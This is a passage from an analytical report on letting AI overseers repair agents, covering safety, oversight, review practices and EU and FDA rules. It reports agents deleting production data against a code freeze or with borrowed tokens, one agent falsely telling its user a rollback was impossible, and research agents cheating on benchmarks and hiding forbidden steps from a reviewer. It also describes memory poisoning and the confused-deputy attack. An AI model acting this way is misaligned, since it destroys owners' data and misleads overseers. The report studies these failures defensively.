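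The researchers also read the cases where a memory turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of these memories described how to carry out an action, and some of the actions were harmless in one setting but dangerous in another, such as lighting something in a house. Retrieving more memories made the agents less safe, even though each memory was harmless on its own.

But part of the increase came from the agent becoming more competent. In 38.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's cases in the household test, the memory mainly helped the agent write its commands in the right format. Earlier, the agent had failed to do harm only because of formatting mistakes. A real repair is likely to have the same effect. If a shop's refund agent often fails to complete payments, fixing the payment tool will also let it complete payments that should never have been started.

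Deployed agents also receive harmful requests, and they can remember refusing them. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, these memories reduced unsafe behaviour but also made the agents refuse harmless requests. The refund agent could then make fewer payments to fraudsters but also deny honest customers their refunds more often.

Zhao and colleagues' results extend the evidence on memory to models from late 2025, which are no longer the strongest. The results don't cover changes to tools, workflows or weights. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes a related risk for agents that store reusable procedures, known as skills. An agent might learn an unsafe procedure and store it under an ordinary label such as "monitoring". When a later, harmless task mentions monitoring, the agent retrieves the procedure and does something nobody asked for.

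### Corrupted logs and memory

An overseer bases its fixes on traces, ratings and memories, so anyone who can write to those can influence the fixes. The shop's customers can do this because the traces contain whatever they type. If many customers claim that the agent wrongly refused them a refund, the overseer may diagnose a fault that doesn't exist and loosen the refund rules. They don't need access to the agent's code, because the overseer makes the change.

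Test material carries the same risk. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) uses the Darwin Gödel Machine and two similar systems as case studies of how poisoned benchmarks can contaminate agents that modify themselves. A persistent fix based on false evidence is worse than misleading an agent once, because the fix remains after the evidence is gone. The shop can reduce the risk by recording where each piece of evidence came from and by checking complaints against records that customers cannot write to, such as payments and deliveries.

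### Repairs that made models safer

Automated repair can also improve safety if the score measures safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 retrain other models to address ten known failures, including deception, flattery of users, leaks of private data and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents read the research literature, proposed training methods, tried them on a small model for about 30 minutes at a time, and shared their results.

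The scoring made it hard to gain on one test by doing worse on another. Each failure had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark *b*, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method achieved:

closed(b) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

They then combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* values and takes the *n*th root. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. A method that closes none of the gap on any one benchmark scores zero. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

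The leading method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They reduced the bad behaviour in nearly all settings of Petri, an automated audit that simulates situations likely to provoke it. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests, as one would expect if it is easy to raise a single score without fixing the fault.

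In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 retrained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the retrained model reached 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released version. This result is less convincing than the others because Sonnet 5 had been optimising for that same audit.

Some of the automated researchers cheated, and a monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier score. In ten, it copied the format of a benchmark in its training data, and in eight, it tried to hide a forbidden step from the reviewing model. Some methods involved more than one of these. None of the 39 became a method that the human researchers reported. The reviewer that confirmed the cheating was also based on Claude Opus 4.8, so it may share blind spots with the agents, and the true rate could be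 higher. Chen and colleagues, two of whom work at or with Anthropic, add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

Their setting differs from the refund shop's in several ways. People had already named the failures and chosen the benchmarks. The agents repaired a separate model that served no customers, so a bad attempt harmed nobody. A separate evaluator scored the results, the operating system kept the hidden test data out of the agents' reach, and another model had to approve the code before each run. The misevolution study tested agents whose improvement process aimed only at better performance on ordinary tasks.

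The shop could copy some of this by adding test conversations in which a stranger asks for someone else's refund, rejecting any fix that makes the agent pay the stranger, and storing the conversations where the overseer can't read or edit them. These tests would have stopped the overseer from deleting the identity check. They would not help with a danger that nobody has thought to test. Chen and colleagues name this as a limit of their own method, since without a benchmark the agents have nothing to improve.

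## What has happened when agents changed live systems unsupervised?

The harms in the misevolution study and the Darwin Gödel Machine happened in experiments. The records from live systems mostly concern agents that write code or run servers. For three cases from 2025 and 2026, there is enough evidence to trace events from the agent's task to the recovery, though someone disputes part of each account.

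### The Replit database

Replit sells a coding agent that builds apps from plain-language descriptions. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, tested it in what NDTV describes as a 12-day experiment. He had declared a freeze, so the agent was supposed to change nothing without his approval. Fortune (2025) reported that it still deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

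The only account of the agent's diagnosis is its own. When Lemkin questioned it, it wrote that it had panicked because database queries came back empty. It may have treated the empty results as a fault to fix, but models write such explanations after the event, and they may not match what caused the action. The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, but the rollback worked, according to his posts, which LatestLY reproduced.

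The freeze seems to have been only an instruction, since the agent still had the access it needed to violate it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that an agent working in development had deleted the live app's data and called this unacceptable. Replit then began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

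Nobody disputes that the agent deleted the data, but people disagree about how serious the incident was. The Stack considered it mostly a social media storm and criticised Lemkin for believing the model's claim about the rollback. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged what the agent told him. A user who believed the rollback claim might have abandoned recoverable data, so an overseer should check backups directly and not rely on the agent's description of them.

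### Kiro and the AWS cost service

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour disruption followed. The *Financial Times* reported this in February 2026, relying on four unnamed people. Landymore's *Amazon’s Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages* summarises that article, and TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* adds that AWS never published its internal report.

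A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let AI agents resolve issues without intervention in at least two outages. The December deletion was therefore probably an attempted repair, but the press accounts don't identify the original fault or Kiro's diagnosis. The employees said the agent had the same permissions as a human operator and didn't need a second person's approval for the change, which AWS normally requires.

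Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically a misconfigured role, and that any tool or manual action could have had the same result. The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon also told the *Financial Times* that Kiro normally asks for authorisation, but that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. It has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

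Both accounts of the December event could be true. A misconfigured role explains why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but it doesn't explain why Kiro chose to, and Amazon's reply doesn't address that.

The dispute over a second outage is harder to settle. Amazon first said the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service", as The Decoder reported. It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The two statements are consistent if the incident involved some internal system, but outsiders can't check whether it did. Amazon also has a commercial reason to defend its agents because, as GeekWire points out, it sells such tools to its cloud customers.

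### A login problem at PocketOS

The clearest case of a harmful repair occurred on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. A Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found that some credentials didn't match. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent decided on its own to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway.

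The agent needed an access token to do that, and it found one in an unrelated file. Crane's company had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed the holder to delete storage. The agent sent one request, and nine seconds later the production database was gone. Its backups seemed to be gone too. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. The next morning, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, according to Tom's Hardware and *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Abdelwahab.

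Crane blames both vendors more than the model. He argues that Cursor's rule against destructive commands was only text the model could disregard, and that Railway's tokens had no limits and its deletions required no confirmation. Railway accepts part of this. Deletions through its API took effect immediately and users couldn't undo them, whereas users had 48 hours to undo deletions made in its dashboard. But Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens did exist, although Railway had not made the choice obvious. He also says that Railway keeps separate off-site backups, and that the deletion had only made PocketOS's backups look unavailable.

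Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to both routes. The delay would have limited this mistake to a short outage, but it doesn't make agents better at diagnosis, and that improvement may take longer. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026), Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, reports that Claude is excellent at reading logs but still confuses correlation with cause in live incidents.

### How automated processes interfere with each other

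Conventional automation can also damage the system it maintains. An AWS outage in Northern Virginia on 19 and 20 October 2025 lasted about 14 and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to a conflict between programs that each worked roughly as designed.

DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through DNS, the internet's address book. One component, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan of addresses. Three copies of another component, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so that updates continue if one copy fails. The outage began in five steps:

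1. One Enactor confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but ran into unusual delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them.
3. The slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main address and replaced the newer plan with its old one. Its earlier check was now out of date.
4. The second Enactor started a clean-up that deleted very old plans, including the one that the slow Enactor had just put into use.
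5. The main address now led nowhere, and the missing plan blocked all further automatic updates.

Engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by hand after a little over two and a half hours. By then the failure had spread to other services, where several automatic recovery processes made things worse.

| Automatic process | Purpose | What it did during the outage | What engineers did |
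|---|---|---|---|
| Server manager | Re-establish contact with physical servers | Queued so many attempts that they expired before it could finish them | Limited new work and restarted some of the managers |
| Load balancer health checks | Remove faulty machines from service | Removed healthy machines whose network settings had not arrived yet | Switched off automatic failover |
| Redshift host replacement | Replace database machines with expired credentials | Left databases unusable while they waited for new machines that could not start | Stopped the backlog of replacements from growing |

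The health checks show how a wrong diagnosis can make a problem worse. As healthy machines alternately failed and passed their checks, the checking system became overloaded and its results arrived late. The delays triggered failovers that took more capacity out of service. AWS is now limiting how much capacity a load balancer can remove this way. It also switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the timing fault.

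The refund shop could have the same problem with two overseers. Suppose one copies the agent's instructions, corrects the returns window and spends six hours testing the new version. Meanwhile, the other installs a rule that stops duplicate payments. When the first overseer installs its version, the duplicate-payment rule disappears because the copy was made before the rule was added. This happens even though both fixes passed their tests. To avoid it, the software that installs changes could check, just before installing one, that the live version is still the one the overseer copied, and refuse the change if it isn't.

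Two overseers can also undo each other's work indefinitely. If one shortens the agent's replies to save money and the other lengthens them to reduce complaints, each one's score will improve whenever it makes a change. Shared records of recent changes and a limit on how often either may edit the same part of the agent would help.

An agent can get into such a loop alone if it tries to repair the effects of its own repairs. Seifert (2026), in *My pipeline inspector got hands*, describes an agent that fixes failed data-processing jobs. To prevent this kind of loop, its repair tool refuses to act on a run that an earlier repair started, and allows at most three attempts per job in 24 hours.

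Constellation Research's *AWS delivers outage post mortem* asks what will happen when AI agents amplify faults as AWS's automation did. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) treats agents that respond to outages as another form of control automation, and expects them to fail in strange ways because he considers them the most complex software people have built. The comparison with AWS gives one reason to take this prediction seriously. AWS's engineers could reconstruct the conflict in their automation from fixed code, but an agent may choose a different action the next time, so a conflict between two agents could be much harder to reproduce.

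### Replit's Monitoring Agent

On 22 October 2026, fifteen months after Lemkin lost his database, Replit announced an agent that can repair live apps without waiting for approval. Its earlier App Monitoring feature gave the agent less autonomy. According to Replit (2026), a user whose app had gone down could ask the agent to investigate, and the agent would read the logs and code and propose a fix.

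According to Cortright (2026), in *Replit Monitoring Agent*, when the new agent receives an alert, it examines the app's logs and metrics, identifies the cause, makes and validates a fix, deploys it and reports what it changed.

Replit describes three safeguards. Users have to turn on automatic fixing, and they decide separately whether the agent may publish its fixes. The agent validates a fix before publishing it. Afterwards, it sends the user a summary. Replit also saves checkpoints of an app's code, settings and database contents, which users can restore, but Cortright doesn't say whether the Monitoring Agent restores one automatically when a fix fails.

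The announcement doesn't explain what validation involves either. It could mean repeating the user's failed action, or just confirming that the app starts. A startup check alone could miss a bad fix. For example, an agent might stop a checkout page from crashing by skipping the tax calculation, and the app would then start normally but charge the wrong amount.

Cortright gives no success rate, and there appear to be no independent results yet. Replit says in its documentation only that the agent will "attempt" fixes. The emailed summary is a weaker safeguard for Replit's customers than it would be for a large company, because Cortright is addressing people who have no on-call engineer, and many of them may be unable to judge from an email whether a code change was sensible.

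Amazon's Kiro team gives its agent less freedom. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms from the service that connects Kiro's users to its models. Only 3.1% of its tool calls do anything other than read data. At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm for stalling replies went off. Within 14 minutes the agent had written a diagnosis with evidence and a recommended action, and an engineer decided what to do.

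Seifert's agent has about as much autonomy as Replit's, but he explains its checks in more detail. The agent edits the failed job's code, deploys the new version and runs the job again. If that run fails, the agent reverses the change. It may do this only when it reports high confidence in its diagnosis, and Seifert can disable it with a switch. A successful run still doesn't prove that the job loaded the right data, and the confidence requirement relies on the agent to judge its own diagnosis.

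### What incident reports cannot show

Three bad outcomes don't give a failure rate, because nobody has published the number of unsupervised repairs. The rate would be one in 1,000 if agents made 3,000 such repairs during this period, but one in a million if they made three million. Even a reliable rate would need to be compared with that of human operators, who also delete databases by mistake. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but that means little without counts for work done with and without them.

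The reports of success come from vendors. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) announces a product from the company Cognition. By the company's own figures, the product handles thousands of live alerts a day, dealt with half of one customer's incidents from start to finish, and solved every task on SREGym, a test based on real outages. Handling an alert may mean only investigating it, so the daily total can't be read as a count of repairs.

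Seifert's system logs every repair attempt, including failed fixes and both successful and failed rollbacks. If companies published such logs and added the faults they discovered later, researchers could estimate how often unsupervised repairs do harm.

The incidents that become public are also unusual. AWS promises a public report only for events with broad and significant effects on customers, which the Kiro disruption didn't have. It became public because employees spoke to a newspaper. Lemkin and Crane are founders who described their losses on social media. In all three cases the agent deleted something, which people notice quickly, whereas a repair that makes invoices slightly wrong may never be reported.

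Incident databases don't solve this problem, and they add errors. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, says that the Replit case caused permanent data loss, although Lemkin got his data back. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) presents at least two outages as fact, despite Amazon's denial. The AI Incident Database, a separate catalogue, includes Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), which dates the PocketOS deletion to "Friday, April 25", although that day was a Saturday. Early news reports can also mislead. The Indian Express' *‘No warning, no confirmation’* describes lasting gaps in PocketOS's data because it was published before the full recovery.

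The three agents changed databases and cloud environments, not their own instructions, memory or weights. Replit's Monitoring Agent likewise repairs customers' apps. These cases are therefore good evidence of what a wrong diagnosis can do when an agent has broad permissions, but weak evidence about agents that modify themselves.

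## Which fixes should a person approve?

The overseer can find a fault, write a repair and test it, but the shop still has to decide which repairs can go live before anyone reads them. Companies that sell software for this work disagree, partly because they are guarding against different failures.

### What vendors and researchers advise

AWS's *AGENTREL05-BP02 Facilitate reliable adaptation through evaluation-driven improvement cycles* warns against agents that change themselves while serving customers. Customer feedback is noisy, so an agent that acts on it immediately may get worse, and a bad automatic update reaches every copy of the agent at once. AWS recommends testing each change offline and then releasing it gradually. It doesn't require a person to approve the change, and it lists less manual work as a benefit. An overseer could follow this advice by testing a fix overnight and releasing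 it to 5% of customers in the morning, without anyone reading the fix.

Sentry, which sells error-monitoring software, advised against building systems that deploy their own fixes. Its *Your agent can't fix what it can't see*, from May 2026, described a workflow in which an agent investigates a live error, writes a small fix with a regression test, and opens a draft pull request, which is a proposed code change that others can inspect. A person then decides whether to merge it into the main code. Sentry's own figures support that caution, since fewer than half of its automatic fixes were merged, and the share had risen only from 41% to 46% in six months. The unmerged fixes weren't necessarily wrong, because developers may have preferred another solution or never looked at them.

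Two months later, Sentry's *Signal* claimed that simple, well-understood failures now resolve on their own. Its examples vary in how much they leave to software. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has agents diagnose crashes and write fixes, but a person reviews every fix. At Factory, which sells coding agents, an agent created a missing database index by itself and resolved the problem within minutes. The error message had named the exact index, so the repair required little judgement.

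Salesforce, which has a commercial interest in companies running many agents, argues that manual approval can work for one or two agents but that "governed autonomy" becomes necessary at 10 to 100. The number of fixes probably matters more than the number of agents. If 100 agents each get one fix a night and each review takes 15 minutes, reviewers need 175 hours a week. A single agent with 20 fixes a night would need 35 hours.

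Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* that people should stay involved because models invent facts, misunderstand vague goals and can't be held legally responsible. They acknowledge that researchers rarely measure how much work human involvement creates. A named reviewer can be held responsible for a bad refund rule at the shop, but will prevent it only if they notice the problem.

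### How well people review

Much of the evidence comes from programmers who review code written by agents, which is similar to reviewing an overseer's fixes. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 11,429 such reviews by 400 people over seven months. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the reviewers' earliest tenth of reviews to 42.4% in their latest tenth, while requests for changes halved and comments per review fell by 22%. Approval rose less between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Over the same months, approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not become more lenient with everyone.

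Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload is the most likely explanation. But they did not measure code quality, and the agents received updates during the study, so the code may have improved. Better code would also lead reviewers to approve more and comment less. Approval followed a reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is some evidence against better code as the explanation, although each reviewer's experience also increases over time. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a backlog but doesn't show how long reviewers spent reading.

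Often no person reviews the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests, and people took part in reviewing only about 16%. These totals can be misleading because a few very active projects may dominate them. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calculated rates for each project and found that the typical project merged almost nothing without a review.

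The comparison with human authors is also less alarming than it looks, because in projects with both kinds of author, Duma and colleagues' counts imply that people took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. About a quarter of people's comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing test, compared with fewer than 2% of their comments on human work.

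Agents' code can also take longer to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-written code than human-written code. Having other agents do the reviews has not clearly solved this. In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026), developers merged 45.2% of agent-written pull requests that only AI had reviewed, compared with 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. AI review didn't necessarily cause the gap, because people may choose to review more promising pull requests. But the AI reviewers' comments often gave developers little to act on.

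None of this measures how often reviewers miss a mistake. Experiments with other tasks come closer:

- In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people wrote rules for what an agent could do alone and what it had to ask about. Under these rules, the agent still carried out 148 actions that went too far, and users had personally approved 133 of them. A design that relied on people's approval throughout, without such rules, blocked more of these actions, so human approval isn't useless.
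- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They corrected wrong labels less often when a correction took extra effort.
- In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants identified something, then saw AI advice. The advice led 9.0% of a public sample to switch to a wrong answer, but only 3.9% of American military cadets. Training may explain the difference, though the two groups differ in many other ways.

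Reviewers also do badly when they get too many requests or too little information. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports that software practitioners clicked through familiar requests and sometimes skipped reviews when short of time. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that users must supervise the agent while doing their own work. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the search company Perplexity consider this "approval fatigue" a core weakness of approving actions one by one.

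*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, users couldn't tell from the request what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. The refund shop could make the same mistake by showing its reviewer only the sentence that the overseer proposes to add. A list of past conversations that would end differently with that sentence added would be much more useful.

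The shop can measure how good its reviewers are by planting known faults among the requests and counting how many they catch. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends this method. The shop would need to plant quite a few faults, because if a reviewer catches 14 of 20, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. The report also recommends setting a maximum workload per reviewer. When the queue exceeds that limit, the shop should slow the agents down or add reviewers rather than expecting them to read faster.

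### A rule for choosing

Reviewers can spend more time on each fix if they receive fewer of them. Suppose the overseer writes 40 fixes a week and an engineer has five hours to review them, or 7.5 minutes for each. If software can safely install 32 of them without review, the engineer has 37.5 minutes for each of the other eight.

The choice can depend on four properties of a fix: whether the shop can undo it, how far its effects reach, how soon the shop can measure the result, and whether it touches permissions, safety rules or an evaluator. Reversibility, reach and measurability combine into a rough estimate of the loss from a bad fix:

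E = s × d × h

Here s is the number of sessions a day that the fix could spoil, d is the number of days before monitoring exposes the harm and the shop rolls the fix back, and h is the loss per session that a rollback can't recover, such as money already paid out.

Changes to permissions, safety rules and evaluators don't fit this formula because they can change the numbers in it. A weaker evaluator may never expose the harm, which makes d indefinitely long, and a wider permission can greatly increase h. The shop could therefore use the following rule:

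1. If a fix touches permissions, a safety rule or an evaluator, a person approves it.
2. If the shop couldn't measure the result within two weeks, a person approves it.
3. If E for the first stage of the release is above a limit that staff have set, a person approves it.
4. Otherwise, software tests the fix, releases it in stages and reports what it did.

Reid and colleagues recommend a similar division for agents' actions. Automated policy handles reversible, low-risk ones, while people review any that are irreversible, new, uncertain or high-impact.

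The table applies the rule to five fixes. About 5% of the shop's 10,000 weekly sessions concern refunds. Each release goes first to 5% of customers, and the limit for E is $200. The estimates assume the worst case, in which a bad fix ruins every session it can affect.

| Fix | What could go wrong | Loss in the first stage | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the stale "14 days" line | The agent pays refunds that it should refuse | 3.6 sessions × 1 day × $40 = $143 | Software |
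| Have the order tool return every page at once | Lookups fail and customers wait until the shop restores the old tool | 71 sessions × 1 day × $1 = $71 | Software |
| Shorten old tool results to save money | The agent forgets details and customers have to write again | 71 sessions × 7 days × $0.50 = $250 | A person |
| Stop the rare leak of customer data | The repair fails and nobody notices | Not measurable within two weeks | A person |
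| Skip the identity check for refunds under $20 | Strangers collect other people's refunds | Not calculated, because the fix touches a safety rule | A person |

Starting with a small share of customers saves money only when a few bad sessions are enough to expose the fault. A few are enough for the returns window, because an automatic check catches a wrong window at once. For the shortened tool results, starting with 2% of customers to avoid a review would seem to reduce the loss to $100, but a smaller trial also takes longer to expose a problem. If the shop needs about 500 sessions to notice the harm, those sessions will cost $250 whether they take one week or three.

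A person can't quickly measure whether the leak repair worked either, but can test it by putting fake customer records in a copy of the shop and trying to make the agent reveal them. Approval also takes time. We estimated earlier that the leak causes $10,000 a week in expected losses, so a 13.5-hour wait costs about $800, and this repair should be reviewed first.

Current practice partly contradicts the rule. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that, in projects that sometimes merge code without a review, 69% of agents' changes to tests got no review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. A weakened test can let many bad fixes through, because tests are the evaluators for every later fix. Developers may consider tests harmless because customers never use them. Salesforce also lists evaluators and permission sets among the parts that a self-improving agent can change, although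 it wants several kinds of evidence, often including human judgement, before accepting a change.

### Limits that hold without a reviewer

The rule works only if the shop can tell what a fix affects, and checking which file an edit changes isn't enough. An overseer with permission to edit only the advice on tone could write "be generous and don't insist on the refund limit". The shop should therefore keep its safety rules in a protected part of the instructions and also enforce the most important ones in code. If the payment tool rejects refunds above 100, editing the instructions can't raise the limit.

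The shop can also divide the authority to propose, test and deploy fixes among three programs. The first writes fixes but can't access the live agent. The second runs tests that the first can't read or edit. The third installs only versions that have passed, and can't change them. LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor* describes a similar division among agents that respond to alerts. One investigates and writes a plan, another checks the plan against the original alert, and a third writes the code and asks the on-call engineer to review it. The checking agent can rewrite the plan, or reject it and pass the problem to a person.

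Separate roles protect the shop only if each program also has its own credentials. If all three programs use one account, a faulty proposer could install its own fix. Separating the roles also does little to catch problems that all three programs tend to miss.

Narrow permissions need similar care, because one agent can use another's. For example, an overseer that isn't allowed to pay refunds might ask the refund agent, which is allowed to, to "test" a payment. The refund agent obeys because the message looks like a legitimate instruction. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. Reid and colleagues recommend checking authority again at every sensitive action and giving an agent that takes over a task only the permissions the task requires. They also recommend that shutting down an agent should stop any agents it started, because these could otherwise keep running unnoticed.

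To be able to roll back a fix, the shop should keep old versions of the instructions, memory, tools and workflow together, since an old instruction may not work with a new tool. It should also store the version number with each trace. If version 212 turns out to have paid the wrong customers, staff can find every payment it made and try to correct the mistakes.

Capping the number of fixes limits the total loss. If the overseer may install at most five fixes a week and each may risk up to $200 in its first stage, bad fixes can cost at most about $1,000 a week at that stage, if the estimates are right. Without the cap, the overseer could install 50 fixes that each stay below the $200 limit. When refunds suddenly go wrong, it is also easier to find the change responsible among five than among 50.

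These measures limit what a bad fix can do, but they don't ensure that a fix is sensible. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions and still did more than anyone had asked. For example, an overseer with permission to edit the advice on returns could rewrite all of it to correct one number.

### How the law treats systems that change themselves

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider has to show in a conformity assessment that the system meets requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. *Article 3(23)* defines a "substantial modification" as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Correcting a spelling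 mistake would therefore not count, even if the correction was unplanned.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4). Under the same provision, changes to a system that continues to learn in service don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, evaluated them in the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. The European Commission's text of *Recital 128* describes such learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions.

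These duties probably don't apply to the refund agent. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the eight areas of use that the Act treats as high-risk, which include employment, education and access to essential services but not customer refunds. The rules would matter for a company whose overseer repairs a hiring agent. They were postponed in 2026 and now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems classified as high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those in regulated products, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg.

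It is unclear how a provider could determine in advance what a language model will write. The provider could list the instructions that the overseer may edit, the tests that each edit must pass and the performance limits that the agent must stay within. It is also unclear whether regulators would accept this for free-text edits, and the Commission was still preparing its guidelines in June 2026. CERRE, a research centre whose members include technology companies and regulators, suggests that changes such as retraining the model, revising its instructions, adding tools, reconfiguring safeguards and modifying human oversight may affect compliance. A company that lets software install fixes that its staff used to approve might therefore make a substantial modification without editing the agent.

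Responsibility can also move from one company to another. If a company buys a high-risk hiring agent and its own overseer substantially modifies it, the buyer becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties.

Approving a range of changes beforehand doesn't cover everything they can affect. CERRE gives the example of a hospital with several connected AI systems. An update to the system that scores patients' surgical risk stays within its approved plan and makes the scores more accurate. But two other systems use those scores, and the hospital tested both with the old scores. One of them, the warning system for patients on the ward, may now work less well, although nobody has changed it.

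The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed procedure for medical devices that contain AI. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a manufacturer's plan contain three parts:

- a description of the planned changes;
- the methods for developing, validating and installing them;
- an assessment of their impact.

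The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. Some changes still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The law firm Knobbe Martens says the guidance isn't legally enforceable in itself.

The refund shop could write such a plan voluntarily. The plan might let the overseer edit the advice on returns and order lookups but forbid any change to payments or identity checks. Each edit might have to pass 630 regression cases and go to 5% of customers first. Staff would approve the plan once and review only the fixes that fall outside it. But the FDA's approach works better for changes that a manufacturer can describe beforehand, such as retraining a model on newer data of the same kind, than for free-text edits.
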